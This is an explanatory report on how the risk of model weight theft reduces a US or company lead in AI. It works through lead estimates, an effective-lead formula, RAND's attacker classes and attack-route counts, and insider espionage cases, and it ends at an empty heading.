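# How the risk of model weight theft reduces an AI lead

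## What a lead in AI is, and how large today's leads are

Developers of artificial intelligence, and the governments behind them, usually measure a lead in time. They say, for example, that one company is a few months ahead of another, or that the United States is six or nine months ahead of China. They are comparing AI models, the trained systems that run products like ChatGPT and Claude, and in particular frontier models, the ones at or near the best capability at the time. A lead can shrink as rivals build better models, or almost overnight if a rival obtains a copy of the leader's model.

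### Model weights

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers inside that function that are set by training. The developer starts with more or less random weights, gives the model text with the next word hidden, measures how wrong its guess is, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Chips repeat that step over trillions of words, and further training rewards the model for following instructions and solving problems. The weights then contain what the model has learned, so anyone who has the weights file can run the model with enough chips and fairly standard software, and the original developer cannot switch that copy off.

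Making such a file is expensive. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a review of the industry in the second quarter of the year, puts the cost of developing a cutting-edge model at billions of dollars. Only five companies had been able to spend that much, and in the author's view three of them had little success. The money goes on compute (the chips and running time needed to train and run models), researchers, data, and many experiments that fail.

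Copying the file requires none of this. Developers rarely disclose how many weights their frontier models have, but an illustrative model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive from an ordinary shop. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that also covers AI risks, describes how four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with their training data in suitcases, 15 hard drives in each, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model there on about 300 rented servers full of Nvidia chips and fly home with it. That model would have been their own, but a stolen one would be just as easy to carry, and the hard part for a thief is getting access to the file.

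### What "months ahead" means

Take a test of ability and some score *s* on it. The leader's best model first reached that score on one date and the follower's best model reached it on a later one, and the lead at that score is the time between them:

lead(*s*) = date the follower reached *s* − date the leader reached *s*

80,000 Hours compares dates in this way when it reports that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months ago. This gap does not directly measure how much worse the Chinese models are, because the field can advance a little or a lot in six months. It also covers only the time the follower took to reach a level that the leader has since passed. The time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level has to be forecast, and it could be longer or shorter.

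The nominal lead is how many months ahead the leader is if nobody steals anything. The effective lead is the lead after allowing for possible theft. It is a range of possible leads, each with a probability, because the leader doesn't know in advance whether a thief will succeed. A developer with a nominal lead of eight months may keep all eight, or have almost no lead if someone steals its newest model next week and has the chips to run it.

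### The claim that theft can end a lead

In letters dated 30 September 2026, US Representative Ro Khanna warned the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI that the American lead in AI could vanish with a single click if China stole the weights of one advanced model. Khanna represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report by Alper, describes the letters. Khanna also warned that all of humanity could be in danger if a hostile non-state group stole the weights, and said that no country's security and economic prospects had ever depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies.

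Khanna was describing what a theft would do, not how likely one is, and there is little public evidence about the likelihood. Alper notes that few cases of anyone stealing model weights are known, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies training their own systems on the outputs of American models, a practice known as distillation. In his letters, Khanna asks for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to reach the weights illegally, and for an account of the defences in place. Senators had already raised the issue in letters that the Office of Senator Banks (2026) published at the end of April. They asked each company whether it believed it could "robustly secure model weights" against Chinese attackers, and how many people had privileged access to the weights.

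The "single click" is also a simplification because it describes only a lead in models. The United States leads in chips too, and no one can copy a chip by downloading it.

### Company, country and internal leads

People use the word "lead" for at least three different gaps, and theft affects each of them differently.

Leads among American AI companies are short and change hands often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra soon afterwards. Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* reported that the two models were level on Epoch AI's composite index of capability and three points apart on Artificial Analysis's index. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. He gave this as the reason a six-week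 delay to Anthropic's next model was "very substantial".

When politicians talk about a lead in AI, they mean the gap between countries. A country's lead is how far its best model, whichever company made it, is ahead of the rival country's best model. Suppose the leading American company is seven months ahead of China and a second American company is two months behind the leader. If China stole the second company's model, the American lead would shrink from seven months to two. A country's lead therefore depends on the defences of every company near the frontier.

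The least visible gap is between the models a company uses internally and those it has released. In the spring of 2026, a leak revealed that Anthropic had a model called Mythos, larger than anything it had on sale. Anthropic believed the model was a step change in cyber capabilities, Zvi reported in *AI #162*. Selected partners received a version in April. Amodei later wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a critic of the company). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has several times given up part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. During those months, customers could compare only released models, and Anthropic's lead on that comparison was shrinking even though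 it was already running a stronger model internally.

Internal models are more valuable to a thief than public ones. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, argued this before the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Unreleased models include the next public releases, which are still being tested, and specialised systems that help with AI research, so a stolen copy could help the thief build the generation of models that follows. The article also warned that Chinese hackers who target unreleased models might come to know more about them than American officials do.

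China may have unreleased models too. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that Chinese developers quite possibly have very good private systems, and that Americans would be foolish to assume otherwise. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives evidence against this, reporting that Chinese laboratories tend to rush their models out, while OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable ones in house for months.

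### How large the leads are

Most published figures on AI leads concern the gap between the United States and China. Some are measurements, some are personal judgements, and one is a policy goal from Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. In public debate, people often cite them side by side as if they were the same sort of number.

| Source of the figure | As of | US lead over China | Basis |
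|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk | December 2026 | about 7 months on average | Measurement; models dated by public release |
| ChinaTalk's author | December 2026 | about 9 months | Epoch's figure plus 2 months for unreleased models |
| 80,000 Hours | late 2026 | about 6.5 months | Scores across dozens of tests |
| David Sacks, cited by Axios | June 2026 | 6 to 9 months | Judgement of a former White House official |
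| Amodei, paraphrased by Freedom Bunker | November 2026 | rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Judgement of a company head |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | at least several months | Estimate that the company calls uncertain |
| Anthropic | for 2028 | 12 to 24 months | Policy goal |

Epoch's figure deserves the most weight because it comes from tracking many models over time. The estimate from 80,000 Hours is close to Epoch's, but the two may share data, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, gave a range that contains Epoch's average but didn't explain how he arrived at it. Amodei's phrase "rarely more than" makes his 6 to 12 months a rough upper limit, which is compatible with a typical gap of seven months.

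Anthropic's 12 to 24 months is the lead the company believes the United States and its allies might secure by 2028 if they act now on Chinese access to American chips and on distillation. In the same paper, Anthropic describes the current lead as only "at least several months". Quoting 12 to 24 months as the current lead at least doubles the low end of Sacks's range.

The lag does not seem to have changed much over the past year and a half. The Cipher Brief article reported an expert estimate of 7 to 10 months in early 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled American investors with a cheap and capable model. That estimate came from different people and methods than the current one, so comparing the two can rule out little beyond a collapse or a doubling of the gap.

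Most leading Chinese developers have published the weights of their best models, so the Chinese lag has also been a rough guide to how long the public waits for a free equivalent of an American frontier model. It is becoming a less reliable guide because, according to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models private.

### Why the figures disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. In June 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, drew praise in Silicon Valley for matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, meaning tasks in which the model takes many steps by itself. Axios reported this alongside the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which suggested that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage in quality. ChinaTalk finds China closest to the United States in agentic coding, so an analyst who looks only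 at that will find a shorter lag than one who averages dozens of tests. Also, once the leader scores near 100 per cent on a test, it cannot pull further ahead on that test, and the follower appears to catch up even if the real gap has not changed.

The size of a measured lead depends on the dates used as much as on the tests. Epoch counts from a model's public release, the only date that outsiders can reliably observe. If the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does, this method understates the lead. ChinaTalk adds two months to correct for that, which is its author's personal estimate. The correction could be larger for a single model such as Mythos, which was held back for four months, from February to June, but one unusually dangerous model is a poor guide to the average.

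A third source of disagreement is the difference between having a capable model and having the compute to make and use one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that compute alone should give the top American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. According to ChinaTalk, the institute bases this on past trends and on the American laboratories having access to roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. The observed lead is about half as long, and the institute attributes the difference of six and a half months to distillation.

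A simple rule reproduces these numbers. Suppose that each doubling of compute is worth a fixed number of months, *d*. A compute advantage of *R* times is then worth

lead = *d* × log₂(*R*)

A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, *d* is about 3.25 months. Closing half the gap takes two doublings, or four times the compute, which matches 80,000 Hours' comparison of the benefit of distillation to a fourfold increase in Chinese chips. These estimates depend heavily on how much time a given compute advantage is worth. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 essay, equated a tenfold advantage with one to two years. At that rate, a sixteenfold advantage would be worth about 14 to 29 months, and the institute's estimate of 13 would be at least slightly too low.

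The compute ratio depends on what the analyst counts. Astral Codex Ten put the total American advantage at ten times. The figure of 16 compares what the leading laboratories can actually use, including rented chips. 80,000 Hours puts the difference in manufacturing at about 50 times, though China makes up part of the difference by buying, smuggling and above all renting American chips. A lag measured by test scores doesn't reflect any of these ratios, because a country could match the best American model on every test and still be able to run far fewer copies of it. Test scores also don't measure how quickly a country puts its models to use. According to Astral Codex Ten, China is most likely to dominate in applications, such as factories and drones, where a country with slightly older models could come out ahead by deploying them faster.

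The people giving these estimates also have a stake in them. Sacks used his estimate of six to nine months to argue that "every month counts", and 80,000 Hours points out that he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said China was "nanoseconds behind" while arguing for permission to sell it more chips. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, and a real but fragile lead is a good argument for them. Zvi, who has no chips or models to sell, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if the question is whether China could advance the frontier by itself (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). That view gets some support from ChinaTalk, which estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without American advances to follow.

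The most useful of these numbers for judging the risk of theft is the gap between China's best model and the best model a thief could take. That gap is about seven months if the thief can reach only released models, and closer to nine if the thief can reach models that American companies are still testing. The extra two months are the part of the estimate that outsiders are least able to check.

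## How to calculate an effective lead from a nominal one

The number of months a leader can count on depends on four quantities: its nominal lead, the chance of a theft, how far behind the thief would still be with the stolen model, and how much of the possible catch-up the thief would achieve. The formula below illustrates how they combine, using round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. Some of these quantities lack firm estimates. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists among its open questions how likely Chinese projects are to obtain American weights and how common espionage is in comparable industries.

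### The formula

Let *L* be the nominal lead in months, and let *p* be the probability that a given attacker obtains the weights within some period, such as the coming year.

*G* is the gap that remains after a theft if the thief makes full use of what it took. It equals the age of the stolen version plus the time the thief needs to put it to use, since the leader keeps improving in the meantime. A thief that takes a month-old model and needs another month to get it running is two months behind, so *G* = 2. *G* is at most *L*, because a thief whose own best model is more advanced than the stolen one would use its own.

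The last quantity, *f*, is the share of the possible catch-up that the thief achieves, from 0 to 1. The most a thief can gain is *L* − *G* months, and one that is short of chips or of experienced engineers will gain less. After a theft, the leader has

lead after theft = *L* − *f*(*L* − *G*)

This happens with probability *p*. With probability 1 − *p*, the leader keeps all of *L*. The average of the two outcomes is

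mean lead = (1 − *p*)*L* + *p*[*L* − *f*(*L* − *G*)] = *L* − *pf*(*L* − *G*)

Dividing the expected loss by *L* gives the discount, the proportion of the nominal lead that the leader should expect to lose:

discount = *pf*(1 − *G*/*L*)

### A worked example

ChinaTalk estimates the nominal American lead over China at nine months once unreleased models are counted. If *G* = 2, *f* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.5, the possible catch-up is seven months. The thief achieves 80 per cent of that, or 5.6 months, so a theft cuts the lead to 3.4 months. With a 50 per cent chance of theft, the mean lead is 6.2 months, a discount of 31 per cent.

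The mean of 6.2 months is a poor guide to planning, though, because the leader will have either nine months or, if there is a theft, 3.4. Suppose the leader has a plan that needs six months, such as a long programme of safety testing before it trains its next model. The plan has a 50 per cent chance of fitting within the lead, and a theft would leave it 2.6 months short. A plan that needs eight months has the same chance of fitting, even though it is longer than the mean. A plan that needs three months fits whether or not there is a theft.

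It is therefore useful to know how likely the lead is to last as long as the plan requires. If the plan needs more time than the leader would have after a theft, but no more than *L*, its chance of success is 1 − *p*. A longer nominal lead may not raise that chance. Going from nine months to 12 raises the mean from 6.2 months to eight, but a theft would still leave only four months, so the six-month plan still has a 50 per cent chance. For the plan to succeed despite a theft, the nominal lead would have to be 22 months, near the top of the range that Anthropic hopes for by 2028. If the leader instead stays nine months ahead and cuts *p* to 0.1, the plan has a 90 per cent chance of success.

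### Longer leads lose a larger share

With the same *G*, *f* and *p*, the discount grows with the nominal lead:

| Nominal lead (months) | Lead after theft | Mean lead | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 13% |
| 6 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 27% |
| 9 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 31% |
| 12 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| 24 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 37% |

This happens because *G* doesn't depend on how far behind the thief started. A follower two years behind that steals a month-old model skips almost the whole two years, while one three months behind skips very little. As *L* grows, the discount approaches *pf*, which is 40 per cent here. Each extra month of nominal lead adds 0.6 months to the mean, but only 0.2 months to the lead that remains after a theft.

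By this calculation, a rival that is only two months behind gains nothing from stealing the weights, because its own next model will be ready about as soon as the stolen one. Leading American companies are often about that close to each other, so they have much less to gain from one another's weights than a Chinese company does.

### From a security level to a yearly probability

The theft probability is the hardest input to estimate, but an estimate can start from the developer's security level. RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5 and matches each level to a class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, defines these levels numerically, so that a developer meets a level if it has a 95 per cent chance of withstanding an attempt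 by the matching attacker to steal its frontier weights in under two months.

A developer that only just meets this standard has a 5 per cent chance of losing its weights in any two months in which such an attacker tries. If the periods are independent of one another, the chance of at least one theft in *n* periods is

*p* = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

A year contains six two-month periods, so the yearly probability of theft is about 26 per cent. If *p* is 0.26 instead of 0.5, the nine-month lead has a mean of 7.5 months, a discount of 16 per cent. The original *p* of 0.5 corresponds to a risk of about 11 per cent every two months, roughly twice what the standard allows. To keep the yearly risk to 5 per cent, a developer would have to withstand about 99.1 per cent of two-month attempts.

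The definition also covers only one attacker at a time. Two attackers at the developer's level, working separately all year, would raise the risk to 46 per cent. The definition gives no figure for an attacker above that level, and the risk could be far higher.

Independence is a convenient assumption that could easily be wrong, and the true yearly figure could be lower or higher than 26 per cent. It would be lower if the 5 per cent mostly reflects doubt about whether the defences have a serious hole at all. Suppose there is a one in 20 chance of such a hole, and an attacker who can exploit it will do so within two months. If no theft occurs in those two months, that attacker poses no further risk, so the total risk for the year is still 5 per cent. Defenders also learn from failed attacks and close the routes the attackers tried.

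Attackers also learn. According to Dean, who follows RAND's descriptions, standard operations by leading state agencies last about a year and top-priority ones last several years. Two months is a small part of such a campaign, in which attackers recruit insiders and map the network before they try to copy anything. If the risk starts at 5 per cent and rises by five percentage points in each two-month period, the chance of a theft within the year is 69 per cent. The same security level could therefore mean a yearly risk of 5 per cent, which discounts the nine-month lead by 3 per cent, or a yearly risk of 69 per cent, which discounts it by 43 per cent.

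AI may change the rate of theft. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, treat it as an open question whether AI will shorten how long secrets last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that AI could help developers prevent cyberattacks reliably, but that nobody yet knows whether it will favour attackers or defenders. Either way, a probability based on this year's attacks could soon be out of date.

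### Thefts that nobody notices

So far the leader has known whether a theft took place. In practice it may not, and then it has to plan on the basis of what it has and hasn't detected. Let *d* be the chance that the leader detects a theft that has happened, and assume that there are no false alarms. If the period ends without an alarm, the chance that someone has stolen the weights anyway is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

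If the chance of a theft (*p*) and the chance of detecting one (*d*) are both 0.5, a leader that has seen no sign of a theft has a one in three chance of having missed one. Such a leader, if nine months ahead, should expect a mean lead of about 7.1 months. If it detects 90 per cent of thefts, the chance of a hidden one falls to 9 per cent. Dean is fairly optimistic about detection. In his forecast, China steals the leading American model in early 2027, and the US government finds out within a month.

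*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that stealing weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common moves in all of its simulated AI races. Players often stole in secret, and their victims frequently found out only near the end of the game, when all their work might have been wasted. The games are evidence of how people behave when theft is an option, but they can't show how often it would succeed against real defences.

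A thief also has reasons to hide the theft. *Strategically Acting on Information* (2024) models a player with secret knowledge who pretends to be weak so that the opponent keeps playing. Similarly, a company with a stolen model could use it internally and release only weaker ones. Published comparisons of Chinese and American models would then show the same lag as before the theft, and the leader would keep planning as if it still had its lead.

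### Repeated theft, and gaps that reopen

A thief that succeeds once may succeed again. If the lead is 3.4 months and the thief takes the latest version straight away, the same formula gives 3.4 − 0.8 × 1.4, or about 2.3 months. Further thefts push the lead towards *G*, so a leader whose rival has lasting access to its systems should expect an effective lead of about two months in this example, whatever its nominal lead. This calculation is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes the thief achieves 80 per cent of the remaining catch-up each time. Another copy of the weights won't relieve a shortage of chips, if that is what limits the thief.

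After a single theft, by contrast, the gap may open up again. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a model of how rival countries could agree to pause AI development, helps to show why. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, lets the follower advance in two ways, through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader:

follower's speed = *a* + *δ* × (capability gap)

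Its own research adds *a* each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap. If the leader moves at a constant speed, the gap settles at the size where the follower's total speed equals the leader's. A theft suddenly makes the gap smaller than that. There is then less left to learn from the leader, so diffusion slows down and the follower starts to fall behind again. If the lead was steady before the theft, then *m* months after it the lead is

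lead = *L* − *f*(*L* − *G*)*e*^(−*δm*)

In the constant-speed version of Gan's model, a follower gets about 80 per cent of its progress from diffusion if it is six months behind and would need a year to catch up with a leader that stopped. For a nine-month lead, that share gives a *δ* of about 9 per cent a month. At that rate, the lead in the worked example would recover from 3.4 months to six in about seven months, and to 7.1 after a year. If diffusion supplied only half of the follower's progress, the lead would take about 11 months to return to six.

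These recovery times are rough, and probably too favourable to the leader. The 80 per cent comes from a scenario, not a measurement. The calculation also assumes that the thief's research speed stays the same, although a stolen model might be good at AI research. In Gan's full model, research with the most capable systems he considers is ten times as fast as research with the least capable, given the same compute. If the stolen model speeds up the thief's research enough, the gap may stay closed.

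The same equation shows that a lead in calendar months can differ from the time for which the leader could safely stop. Some strategies use a lead in that way, by pausing development to work on safety. When a leader halts, a follower with a constant research speed catches up in

catch-up time = ln(1 + *δ* × gap / *a*) / *δ*

The possible pause is longer than the lead, because diffusion fades as the follower gets closer and only the follower's own slower research remains. With the figures above, a nine-month lead would allow a pause of about 18 months, and the 3.4 months left after a theft would allow about ten. The theft removes 62 per cent of the calendar lead but only 43 per cent of the possible pause, because it gives the follower the part of the gap that diffusion would have closed fastest. But a late pause is less safe than an early one. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time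 falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year of mutual pause and to 5.7 after two, because both countries keep adding compute while their models stay the same.

### Published models of espionage and leakage

The closest published relative of the formula comes from the economics of innovation. Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus (2022), in *Eavesdropping and Innovation*, study two firms that want to bring the same product to market. Only firm A can make the necessary breakthrough, which it cannot patent, but firm B can develop the product if it learns the secret. At the start, B spends money to raise the probability *μ* that it infiltrates A. If it succeeds, it sees everything A learns as A learns it, and A never finds out. Once A has made the breakthrough, its expected payoff is

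*V*(*μ*) = *μV*(competition) + (1 − *μ*)*V*(alone)

This has the same form as the mean lead above, with money in place of months. If the two firms develop at the same speed and delay costs them very little, competition halves A's payoff.

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, let the thief choose the probability *μ*. Firm B keeps spending on infiltration until a further increase in *μ* would cost more than it is worth, so a more valuable secret attracts more spying. Firm A expects this and gives up on its research sooner, which in turn makes spying less attractive. The two decisions settle at a single equilibrium, and in some cases a larger reward for the product reduces innovation because it attracts so much espionage.

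If AI developers and their rivals behave similarly, *p* should rise with *L*, because a longer lead gives the thief more to gain. Theft would then remove an even larger share of longer leads than the table above suggests. If extending the lead from nine months to 12 also raised *p* from 0.5 to 0.6, the mean lead would be 7.2 months instead of eight, so theft would cancel two of the three months gained.

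Chen and colleagues also consider the case where B can spy only once. B wants to look after A has produced something worth stealing but before A reaches the market. In equilibrium, B picks a random moment within a certain interval, during which A works more slowly. Someone stealing model weights would face a similar choice if they expected the first theft to trigger much tighter security. They might wait for a particularly valuable model, so the average model is a poor basis for estimating the loss.

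Models of AI races mostly treat leakage more simply. Gan's paper models it as certain and continuous, with no individual thefts. He estimates that halving the rate of diffusion, his stand-in for better protection of algorithms, would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5. These figures help compare policies when leakage is steady, but they don't measure the risk of losing most of a lead in a single theft.

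At the opposite extreme, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) leaves out leakage. Each of its two firms chooses a development speed between zero and a common maximum, and the follower can catch up only through its own work. A leader that is six months of full-speed work ahead can therefore stop for six months before a follower working at full speed draws level. Gan's follower would need twice as long. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms hide their internal capabilities, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Spying that only revealed a rival's progress might make restraint easier, but copying the weights would change who is ahead.

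*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) assumes that improvements in hardware and algorithms benefit every developer. The paper calls this a simplification, since a company may be able to keep some innovations to itself. A model with this assumption can't be used to estimate the value of secrecy, because none of its developers has innovations that the others lack.

The models also differ on whether a shorter lead makes a race more dangerous. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the lessons of Soviet atomic spying, applies two earlier models to this question. Neither includes espionage, so the essay uses them to examine what happens if espionage narrows the lead and increases hostility. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, competitors trade safety for speed, and the danger is greatest when they know about each other's progress and the leader is only slightly ahead. Stafford,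 Trager and Dafoe find that close races are sometimes safer, because a follower that is far behind may see reckless development as its only chance of winning. Hostility increases the risk in both models, so the essay concludes that espionage probably makes AI races more dangerous overall.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives every month of lead equal weight. In Gan's scenario, though, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A 3.4-month lead would therefore be minor at the start of that period but very large by the end.

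Things other than weight theft can also reduce the nominal lead. It already reflects current leaks, including distillation, so subtracting their effect would count it twice. New leaks could still shorten the lead, and *Against racing to AGI* points out that operations less ambitious than stealing weights might remove a substantial part of it. Stronger security lowers *p* but may also reduce *L* by slowing the leader down, and the formula includes only the first effect.

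A low probability of theft protects the lead only against copying, and rivals may respond to good security in other ways. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on a possible American project to build superintelligence, describes a dilemma in which adversaries may keep pace with the project if espionage is possible, but the project may provoke military intervention if espionage is impossible.

*p* and *f* have to describe the same attacker. A criminal gang might be able to steal a model but lack the chips to run it widely, so its *f* would be close to zero. A state with large data centres and a strong AI industry might have an *f* of 0.8 or more, and it would also be better at stealing. Multiplying the chance that anyone steals the weights by the catch-up of an average thief would mix up these cases. Each attacker needs a separate calculation that starts from its money, staff, time and access.

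## Who could steal model weights, and with what resources

A defence that stops a hobbyist from stealing an American company's newest model may hardly slow a foreign intelligence service. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorts attackers into five classes. For the report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at frontier AI companies.

### Five classes of attacker

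RAND calls the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each describes the resources behind a single operation, so one government can mount operations of several classes.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists |
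| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has access but much less money and skill | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover | State-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies |
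| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades, and state help | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

According to RAND, the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only the few operations they care about most count as OC5. Whether an AI company faces an OC4 or OC5 operation therefore depends on how much a state wants its models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of protections against OC5 attackers, argues that states will have strong incentives to acquire models that can automate AI research, or to keep rivals from having them.

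A standard state operation (OC4) costs at most $10 million, far less than developing the model it targets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose weights stay private, at hundreds of millions of dollars, and Second Thoughts estimates billions for cutting-edge models. The extra cost to a state may be even lower because, according to RAND, agencies reuse tools and infrastructure they have already paid for. Fear of getting caught may restrain states more than cost does. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on the sabotage of AI systems, notes that a state caught hacking American companies faces diplomatic consequences and possible retaliation.

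### Routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, and estimates how likely each class of attacker is to succeed with each method. For each class, the table below counts the methods with an estimated chance of success of at least 60 per cent. It leaves out OC1 (amateurs) because no method reaches 60 per cent for them.

| Category | Methods | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
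|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws to run unauthorised code | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Misusing passwords and other credentials, or deceiving staff | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Breaking the access control system | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Going around that system, for example through a less secure copy | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Attacks specific to AI systems | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reaching isolated networks or intercepting signals | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
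| Physical access | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Suppliers of equipment, software and services | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| **Total** | **38** | **2** | **13** | **18** | **29** |

RAND gives amateurs a 40 to 60 per cent chance of success with three methods, including attacks on software that the target has failed to update. Two methods are likely to work for a lone professional, compared with 13 for an OC3 attacker. Another 11 become likely to work when a state moves from standard operations to top-priority ones. Six of those 11 involve physical access or human intelligence, so a state that makes stealing a model a top priority can get around good software security.

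RAND's percentages apply to single steps, and a theft usually takes several. If an attacker needs three independent steps and has an 80 per cent chance at each, the chance of completing them all is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. With two independent routes like this, the chance that at least one works is about 76 per cent. An extra barrier therefore helps most if it covers every route. RAND also assumed that the target was an average technology company with basic security, so its percentages should be too high for a well-defended developer.

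The estimates for states are the least certain. RAND's experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and about attackers up to OC3. They disagreed much more about attacks through physical access, suppliers and human intelligence, which account for most of the difference between OC4 and OC5.

### Insiders and rival companies

The experts did agree that insiders are a significant risk. An employee with access to the weights can skip many of the steps an outsider has to complete. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that states are seeking this access by recruiting insiders and getting people hired into remote jobs under false pretences.

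Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, uploaded more than a thousand confidential documents about the design of Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account while he worked there. He was also building AI companies in China and telling investors there that he could replicate the design. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of multiple counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, this was the first American conviction on economic espionage charges specific to AI. Ding took documents, not weights, but his case shows that one insider could remove a great deal of valuable material from a large and experienced technology company.

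Dean assumes that about 0.5 per cent of employees with access to a leading American developer's most important secrets are passing them to the other side. He bases this roughly on the rate of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bombs. If each employee independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy among *n* people is

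1 − 0.995ⁿ

Dean also assumes that about 1,000 people at a leading developer could work with its weights at the end of 2024. The chance of at least one spy among them is over 99 per cent. It falls to 39 per cent with 100 people and about 10 per cent with 20, so cutting the number of people with access is one of the most useful things a developer can do. However, the assumed rate of spies comes from the 1940s and could easily be wrong for a modern company, and a spy who can use a model at work may still be unable to get terabytes of weights out of the building.

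Insiders can also work with outside attackers, a possibility that *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) raises. According to the paper, a model in internal use is probably no easier for outsiders working alone to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. That is somewhat reassuring, because unreleased models are more valuable targets.

A rival company could also steal the weights, and RAND includes industrial espionage in OC3. The risk of prosecution and lawsuits would probably deter a company that is only a couple of months behind, but one that is a year behind has a stronger motive.

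### State espionage in both directions

China has the most obvious motive for stealing American weights, and its hackers have broken into well-defended targets. The Cipher Brief's article on unreleased models lists Microsoft, the US State Department and American telecommunications companies among those targets. It also cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that hacking activity linked to China rose by 150 per cent in 2024.

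Hacking can also help a state find insiders to recruit. In 2015, a breach at the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, exposed the security clearance files of more than 20 million people. The 2026 article in The Cipher Brief attributes the breach to state-linked hackers and argues that such files, combined with stolen health and financial records, can show who is in debt or otherwise vulnerable to pressure. Its authors are developing a secure communications product, so they have an interest in stressing the threat.

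The United States also spies on a large scale. RAND cites a Washington Post report that American agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. It also cites the FBI director's suggestion that China has more than 175,000 hackers, which he made in testimony to a congressional committee that decides on the bureau's funding. Neither number shows how many operations could succeed against a frontier AI company, but both countries clearly have people and money to spare for a target they consider important.

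Dean expects the United States and China to have spies inside each other's AI projects, and he predicted that fear of American cyberattacks would lead China to tighten its security. So far, American agencies have had little reason to steal most Chinese models, because the developers published the weights. They will have more reason if Chinese companies keep their best models private.

### The public record

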